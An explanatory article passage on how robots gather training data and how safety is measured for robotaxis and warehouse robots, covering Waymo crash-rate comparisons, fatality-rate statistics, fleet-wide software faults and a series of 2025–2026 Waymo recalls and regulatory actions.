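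Goldberg expects the rate of data collection to change, and it already has. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours amount to about 11 years of data, although they come from hand-held grippers. A fleet of 100,000 robots recording day and night would produce 100,000 years of data in one year. Factories install about six times that many robots annually, but most repeat the same few movements.

The estimate also assumes that a year of reading is comparable to a year of robot work, and that a robot has to learn as much from movement as a language model learns from text. VLAs built on image-and-text models mainly lack experience of movement, and Zheng and colleagues made substantial progress on this gap with about two years of human video. However, the rough extrapolation from Xiaomi's results suggests that reaching a 1% failure rate would take 800 million hours, or about 92,000 years.

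Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, are more optimistic. According to The Robot Report, they expect the approach behind chatbots to make humanoids capable of surgery, factory work or household service within a few years. Both have products to sell to the humanoid market. Goldberg also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots.

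He proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to do paid work and collect data as they do it. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. That is a large amount for one company, but it covers only parcel handling.

### Simulation and the missing sense of touch

Simulation offers far more practice for the money than any physical source. In 2019, OpenAI used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The real hand solved the cube in about 60% of attempts with easier scrambles and 20% with the hardest. In 2025, NVIDIA said it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations in 11 hours, and that adding this simulated data to real data improved its robot model's performance by 40%.

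Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact, which are difficult to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, doubts that video will solve the problem either. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that human dexterity depends on touch, which companies don't record when they film people's hands. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch alone. People with numbed fingertips become very clumsy at tasks such as striking a match, even though they can see normally.

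The robots in Zheng and colleagues' study observed objects only with cameras, yet they sometimes managed to separate cards and operate syringes. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. The peg experiment supports a milder version, because removing a useful sensor created a limit that extra demonstrations could not overcome. A direct test would train the same robot with and without touch sensors on growing amounts of data. If touch only speeds up learning, the two results should converge, but if it supplies information that cameras can't, the gap should remain.

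### What each source records

| Source | Cost per hour | Variety | Are actions recorded? | Are contact forces recorded? | Do the learner's own mistakes appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | High | Usually low | Yes, exactly | Only with suitable sensors | No |
| Working fleets | Partly paid for by the work | High within the job, low outside it | Yes, exactly | Only with suitable sensors | Yes |
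| Hand-held grippers | Lower | High | Yes, by tracking the gripper | Not usually | No |
| Human video | Very low | Highest | Estimated from images | No | No |
| Simulation | Lowest, once built | Whatever the designers include | Yes, exactly | Calculated, often inaccurately | Yes |

*EgoLive* (2026) adds that hand-held grippers usually suit a particular type of robot, while video of bare hands can also help train robots with fingers.

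The strongest argument for fleets is that they let robots learn from their own mistakes. A person with a hand-held gripper seldom fumbles a box the way a half-trained policy does, so the recordings rarely show how to recover. Pooling such failures took the 96-robot fleet from 79% to 98% on a task it already knew, whereas Xiaomi's curve implies that a comparable improvement would take thousands of times more hand-held data. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the fleet practised one job at familiar workstations while Xiaomi's robots were in unfamiliar places. Still, it suggests that cheap, varied recordings are better for teaching general skills and a robot's own practice is better for making one skill reliable.

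A few laboratory robots or a simulator will produce plenty of mistakes, but a working fleet adds the particular mix of mistakes caused by customers' parcels, kitchens and habits.

### Why robots can't simply copy the car industry

Tesla's data system, a possible model for robotics, depends on two conditions that robot makers lack. First, a car is useful before it can drive itself, so customers pay for the machine that collects the data. Second, the driver uses the same steering, accelerator and brakes that the software will later control, so ordinary driving provides demonstrations at no extra cost.

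People don't buy household robots so that they can wash dishes by controlling the arms remotely. A robot has to be useful before it can be sold widely, but if the fleet argument is right, it has to be widely deployed before it becomes useful. Goldberg acknowledges this problem and suggests starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings don't, then moving on to neighbouring skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them. Dropping a parcel usually costs little, so a few mistakes an hour are acceptable for Ambi's machines. It is not obvious which neighbouring skills would lead from sorting parcels to bathing an elderly person.

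People wearing cameras at work may be a closer equivalent to Tesla's customers than any robot. Ma and colleagues list Egocentric-100K, a dataset of about 100,000 hours of head-camera video from 14,228 workers, mostly in factories. Like Tesla's customers, these workers are recorded while doing something useful, and their employers already pay them to do it. Unlike a car's computer, however, the camera doesn't record the person's actions directly.

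### An experiment with equal budgets

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to spend the same amount on each source. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of teleoperation costs $100 and an hour of human video costs $10. A million dollars would then buy 10,000 hours of teleoperation or 100,000 hours of video. If α is 0.3 and the hours are equally useful, ten times as many hours would halve the failures. To match the video, teleoperation would have to be ten times as informative per hour.

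A fair test would count wages, equipment, repairs, labelling and computing in each budget, and credit a working fleet with whatever it earns. Every version would use the same model and the same small set of final robot demonstrations. Staff who didn't know which version they were testing would then run them all on identical robots, at sites that had supplied none of the data. They would record contact forces and near misses as well as successes.

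The experiment would need several budgets, because the data source that works best at $1 million may not be the best at $100 million. It would also need to test mixtures of sources. One group could spend its whole budget on human video, and another could spend half on video and half on robots practising at work. If the second group's robots failed less often at the new sites, fleets would be supplying something that video doesn't. If they did better only at the sites where the group's robots had practised, each new customer would need a period of practice too.

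## Crash and injury statistics

The fleet-learning experiments counted failed tasks but not injuries. Better injury data exist for driverless taxis in the United States, where companies must report crashes and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive.

Crash counts mean little without mileage. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with 186 more so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. But its driverless cars covered about 5 million miles there in 2024 and about 62 million in the next eighteen months. On those figures, the rate fell from about 14 crashes per million miles to at most 7. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the federal rules on which crashes to report changed in June 2025.

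### The federal crash-reporting order

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order, which requires a company to report a crash if its automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first this included almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. A change in 2025 brought the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one at which people must call the police.

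NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, so they are awkward to use for statistics. The order does not require companies to report mileage. Companies write their own descriptions of each crash and can redact parts of them, and several reports may describe the same crash.

Companies also fill in the same form differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, entered a remote operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 455 of the 456 crashes recorded under "none" from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. A researcher who took "none" to mean all driverless cars would therefore be studying Waymo's crashes almost exclusively.

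Towing is also a misleading measure of damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the reporting company's vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's was. Fleet operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

### The insurance institute's comparison

The most careful outside analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description. That left 736 crashes.

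The three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They ignored the cost of exposed sensors, which a light bump can ruin, and always counted a crash if an airbag had gone off. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They kept both groups, which made up 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

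Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million miles without a driver in the same period, so the rate was

64 / 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.

People driving in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| Area | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
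|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin crash rate is very uncertain, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

Differences in where Waymo and people drove hardly affect the overall figure. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while people drove almost as much in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. Applying each area's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives an expected 192 crashes, and Waymo's 64 is still 67% fewer.

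Waymo vehicles had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81% fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown injury outcome. Even if all seven had hurt someone, and none of the human crashes with unknown outcomes had, Waymo's rate would be 72% lower.

Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, although that difference could be due to chance. The three collisions with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

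### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, but 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there. Teoh and colleagues therefore removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. This makes the comparison fairer for ordinary streets but leaves freeway safety unmeasured. Waymo says it will report freeway results separately once it has driven enough freeway miles.

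Federal estimates suggest that more than half of human drivers' crashes, and about a third of those that cause injury, go unreported to police. Waymo is legally required to report crashes and its cars are covered in sensors, so it probably misses far fewer. To account for this, the researchers kept only the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported. In its own analysis, Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

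The result also depends on how the researchers read brief, often incomplete descriptions. They checked their judgement against signs of police involvement in the records, which appeared in 16% of the crashes they marked "no", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 68% of those marked "yes". Jang repeated the exercise with a language model and written rules, and judged 26.8% of crashes reportable instead of 21.6%. If the driverless Waymo total were higher in the same proportion, Waymo's advantage would fall from 68% to about 61%.

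Omissions in the crash descriptions could cause more serious mistakes. Jang found that many descriptions leave out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. The model marked 17.9% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the description didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they counted airbag crashes from the form itself.

Only a very large error would remove Waymo's advantage. Waymo reported 372 public-road crashes involving its vehicles operating without a human driver during the period. About 203 of these, or 55%, would have to be serious enough for a police report for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. The researchers put the share at 17%, even when they included every "maybe".

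Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures, because only people outside them can be hurt. Waymo's car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. Across all the companies, Jang found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash caused injury.

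Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on having passengers, show a similar reduction. An adjustment to the insurance institute's figures supports that reply. If crashes of empty cars had been as harmful as those of occupied ones, the number of Waymo crashes with an actual or unknown injury would have risen from 21 to about 29, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have shrunk from 75% to 66%. This adjustment is approximate because trips with passengers may use different roads at different times.

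The human crash data covered a wider area than Waymo's. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo didn't operate. Federal mileage data also don't allow an adjustment for time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of crashes involving human drivers, although many of the human crash records don't list a speed limit.

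The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating this average doesn't make a driverless car "safe". *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of insurance claims that partly accounts for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's cars with recent ones that have modern safety features. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, injury claims were 90% less frequent than for those recent cars. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent.

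### Waymo's own figures and its critics

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and adds data from Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The insurance institute's figure is almost the same, at 81%, but the underlying rates differ more than the percentages do.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
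|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

Waymo counts more injuries against its own cars than the institute does, because it includes minor ones that the institute's researchers would not expect anyone to report to the police. But it also uses a much higher rate for human drivers, which it adjusts for under-reporting and weights towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71, compared with 1.27 in the institute's study. The under-reporting adjustment multiplies the rate by only 1 / (1 − 0.32), or 1.47, so most of the gap must come from other choices, particularly the area covered.

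The two analyses use different methods but are not fully independent, since both use Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Removing the under-reporting adjustment would lower Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%. Dividing Waymo's 0.67 by the institute's 1.49 would lower the reduction to 55%, but that figure is too low because minor injuries are counted more fully for Waymo than for human drivers.

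In September 2026, Waymo called the evidence "unequivocal" and said at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure is an estimate of prevented crashes, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the adjustment for under-reporting, it would be about 510. There is good evidence for a large reduction, but not for the precise number.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long researched driverless-car safety, is more sceptical. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he wrote that Waymo's claims were overstated and that it would take years to learn the net effect at scale. He added that even a sound result for Waymo wouldn't apply to other companies. He expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, because people will not accept some dangerous behaviour in return for a better average. Crash rates can miss such behaviour,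 as when a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. However, Waymo supplied the crash descriptions, and a review of crashes cannot show how many a better driver would have avoided.

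A New York report by the traffic expert Sam Schwartz's programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion about serious harm. It compared Waymo's cars nationwide with Uber and Lyft vehicles in New York, and put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times theirs, according to Gothamist, whose article also notes discrepancies in the city's data. Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the finding wrong. Uber and Lyft drivers are a reasonable comparison group, but comparing New York's roads with those of other cities mixes the effect of the driver with that of the place. Waymo has also had so few serious crashes that one more or one fewer would change its rate considerably.

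### Why deaths cannot yet be compared

Suppose fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−rn).

If the true rate were so high that a clean record had only a 5% chance, then rn would equal ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r = 3 / n.

In 2025, 36,640 people died on American roads, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. With about 3.3 trillion miles driven, that is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, which divides three by the rate being tested, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the national one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper cited in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, gives a similar figure of 275 million.

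Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times describes three: a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco, a motorcyclist's crash in Arizona in 2025 and a pedestrian's death in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The comparison should also use the human rate of vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile, rather than deaths per mile, because when two cars collide and one person dies, both cars were in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such involvements among human drivers in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have had about 1.1 such involvements in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove during the study, with about a 33% chance of having none. The absence of deaths was therefore almost no evidence of safety.

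Over 271 million miles, the number of fatal crashes expected at the human rate rises to six. Two of the three fatal crashes fall within the period and areas covered by Waymo's latest analysis. If there were no others, a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the human rate comes from earlier years and wider areas.

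Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo would need a billion miles before anyone could know how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. A billion miles is a sensible target for detecting a halving of the human rate. Human drivers would be involved in about 22 fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet half as dangerous would be involved in about 11. The 95% confidence interval around 11 runs up to nearly 20, which is below 22. At today's mileage, the same fleet would be involved in three fatal crashes instead of six, and the interval around three runs up to almost nine, which is above the human figure of six.

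In June, Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles up to the end of March, roughly 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace the total would reach a billion in early 2030, or sooner if the fleet grows as planned.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference from human drivers can be detected sooner. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 it would expect from human drivers. Even allowing for chance, that is a reduction of at least 85%, provided the human rate is right.

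These calculations assume that one crash doesn't make another more likely. This assumption is weaker for a fleet, because cars running the same policy can make the same mistake on the same day. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives.

### How new software and new roads weaken old evidence

Waymo combines the miles driven by every version of its software. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each version, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers often group different versions of a safety feature. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating the overall effect so far, but the result may not reflect the safety of the newest version, which passengers ride with today.

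Suppose a fleet has driven 271 million miles without a fatal crash, but only 24 million of them on its current software. If only those 24 million miles count, the upper bound on its rate is 3 / 24 million, or 12.5 fatal involvements per 100 million miles. That bound is more than five times the human rate.

Ignoring the old miles is too strict, since a new version usually keeps much of the previous one's behaviour. One way to express this is to give each old mile a weight w between 0 and 1:

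n_effective = n_new + w · n_old.

With w at 0.5, the upper bound is 2.0 per 100 million, just under the human rate of 2.2. With w at 0.25, it is 3.5, which is above the human rate. Whether the same driving record passes therefore depends on how similar someone thinks the two versions are. Simulated tests and close comparisons of the versions' behaviour can inform that judgement, but the crash data can't show which value of w is right.

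A wider operating domain raises the same difficulty even if the software stays the same, because an operator that expands quickly has most of its evidence from places it already knows. Miles driven in Phoenix are little evidence of how safely the cars will handle snow in Denver, where Waymo is preparing to remove its human drivers. Waymo's latest safety analysis covers five areas, although the company opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas in August 2026. The New Republic reports that Waymo suspended service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road.

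### Fleets that publish no mileage

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Zoox reported 18 crashes in California in the first part of 2026, which could be a high or low rate depending on how far its cars drove. Tesla had reported about 14 crashes involving its Austin taxis by early 2026, generally with the descriptions redacted. Many of those taxis also carried an employee who could intervene, so even a mileage total would not give a crash rate for the software alone.

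Baidu has said that its driverless taxis in China average one airbag deployment every 10.14 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.29 per million miles for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 0.05 for crashes in which the Waymo vehicle's own airbag did. Baidu's figure could look better or worse than Waymo's depending on which airbags it counts, and outsiders have no equivalent of the federal crash file to check it against.

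Crash reports without mileage can still show what kinds of crash a fleet has. Jang compared driverless crashes from all companies with police-reported human ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind.

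This suggests that driverless cars seldom run into the car ahead, but it cannot show how often they crash, because a company that halved every type of crash would still have the same mix. There is also little data on companies other than Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes Jang studied under the broader definition.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month by place, separating driverless from supervised miles. They also want each crash to have one clearly marked main record. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* reports that Waymo supports a standard reporting system.

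### Injuries in warehouses and factories

Warehouses have a better measure of exposure, because American employers must record their workers' injuries and hours. The usual rate is

injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 is roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year.

In 2020, the investigative outlet Reveal obtained internal records from 150 Amazon warehouses and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at sites with robots than at those without. Amazon later reported the opposite for 2022, with 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer injuries causing lost time at its robotic sites. The two comparisons cover different years and define injuries differently. Robotic sites also differ from other sites in the work itself, since their workers often handle smaller items and have to work faster.

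A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran of official injury records may partly explain the disagreement. It found that severe injuries were about 40% lower at Amazon's robotic warehouses, but less severe injuries were about 77% higher. Robots that bring shelves to workers save them long walks and some dangerous lifting, but the workers may then repeat the same reach or twist much faster.

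These rates cover a whole workplace, including back strains from fast picking as well as feet crushed by robots, so they cannot show whether a particular policy moves robots safely around people. A better measure would be the number of injuries and near misses caused by robot movements per hour that people spend within a robot's reach, but Amazon doesn't publish that figure.

A review of American records found 41 deaths related to factory robots between 1992 and 2017. In most cases a fixed robot struck a worker, often during maintenance. The approximate number of robots is known, but not the hours people spent near them. The number of deaths per robot would mostly measure how well fences keep people away, so it is of little use for judging robots designed to work without fences.

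| Machines | Public figures on harm | Public figures on exposure | What the figures allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | Individual crash reports | Driverless miles by area | A crash rate |
| Zoox and Tesla taxis | Individual crash reports | No regular driverless mileage | Types of crash, but no reliable rate |
| Baidu taxis | Company summaries | Company totals for distance | A rate that outsiders can't check |
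| Amazon warehouses | Workers' injuries | Hours worked | A rate for the workplace, not the robots |
| Factory robots | Deaths in American records | Number of robots | No rate per hour near a robot |

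## Recalls and incidents: one software fault in many machines

Waymo's cars sometimes repeat one another's mistakes because they run the same policy. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. A few minutes later, another hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles because of these minor collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

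Recall filings and incident reports describe in detail how self-driving cars have failed at closed lanes and stopped school buses, but operators don't publish how many of these situations their cars handled correctly.

### How a shared fault changes the odds

Take a fleet of 4,488 cars, the number Waymo recalled in November 2026, and suppose each has a 0.1% chance of making a certain error on any given day. The expected number of errors is

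np = 4,488 × 0.001 ≈ 4.5 a day,

whether or not the errors are linked. If they are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily count typically strays from that average, is

√(np(1 − p)) ≈ 2.

About 95% of days would then bring between one and eight errors. In the extreme common-cause case, all the cars err together or none do, and the standard deviation is

n√(p(1 − p)) ≈ 142.

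All 4,488 cars would fail together on one day in 1,000, and none would fail on the other days. The operator would have about a 69% chance of no failures in its first year.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two cars' errors, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 2 to 14. Nobody would notice such a weak link by comparing two cars, but across the fleet it makes very bad days much more likely.

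A shared fault does damage only when many machines meet its trigger. At a light show in Melbourne in July 2023, more than 400 of 500 drones fell into the harbour. Australia's transport safety investigators found that the wind was stronger than the drones could handle. The drones were flying programmed routes, so no learned policy was involved, but they all had the same limit and met the same wind. Driverless taxis are spread over many cities and seldom meet the same trigger at the same time, although a power cut in San Francisco came close. A shared fault in their software is more likely to cause a cluster of incidents on one stretch of road.

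### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo reported these events to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

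On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The thirteen entries listed in the filing all happened on three dates, as one would expect from a shared fault. However, the filing also mentions "other events" without listing them.

Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo car that drove through a work zone that month, said it sped up despite the signs and lights. Police chased the car until it left the highway, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

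On June 17, Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles over entries into freeway work zones. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the work zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A software recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. As NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains, American law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already fixed every vehicle.

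An amended version that Waymo filed with NHTSA on July 2 describes the remedy. New software recognized work zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. It installed the software between June 16 and June 29 and began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that public rides returned in July, first in Phoenix.

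Waymo cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The next recall filing lists eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The count in the filing suggests this happened on November 9, but three cars may have entered closures on each date. On November 6, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280.

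California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's spokesman as saying that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in all its other markets, but kept testing with specialists at the wheel.

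On November 19, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles and both generations of its driving system in use, while the June recall had covered only the older one. At the end of November, Waymo was still developing the final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and described the recall as one of the "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

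### School buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to the combination of an existing feature and a new prediction method. The feature moved the car if it was holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

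The first known event was on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between November 5 and 17. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, reporting 12 police citations and no collisions. Local school officials documented more incidents, with 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

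On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy worked. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, but the public version of its document omits the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is separately investigating Waymo cars and school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

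Without the total or the mileage, "a majority" is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the end of the installation and the start of the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 40 in the second, two-thirds would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. Still, any incidents after the correction show that it didn't solve the whole problem.

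Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer. Somebody must also report or record a violation before it can lead to a citation, and the first known event in 2025 didn't lead to one.

### Floods, hand signals and the Cybercab

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood carried it away, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the fleet away from faster roads where flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles. NHTSA accepted the restrictions as an interim remedy but told Waymo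 to file an amended report describing a final one.

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled, but moved forward into another vehicle after passing traffic hid the officer, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which dates the crash to May 8. If that date is right, Waymo took about six months to finish updating the fleet, which it did on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

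| Recall filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hitting a towed pickup | Already installed |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Already installed |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus was stopped | Already installed |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | Interim limits only |
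| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway work zones | Installation under way |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Interim halt to freeway trips |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after an officer's stop signal | Already installed |

A vehicle's design can also be a common cause of problems across a fleet. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's claim that the car meets every applicable federal safety standard, and how far that claim depends on treating some standards as inapplicable. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, although the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety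 probe* (2026) found only 45 registered in Texas at the launch.

NHTSA is investigating the Cybercab's certification and has not alleged a driving fault. One federal standard, for example, requires a foot control for the brakes. Amazon's Zoox, whose taxi also has no steering wheel, obtained an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, whereas Tesla certified the Cybercab itself. Tesla answered NHTSA's questions by the October 30 deadline but asked the agency to keep the answers confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA had not found any violation by then. If it finds one in the basic design, the violation will apply to every Cybercab built that way.

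### Why a fix can fail or do harm

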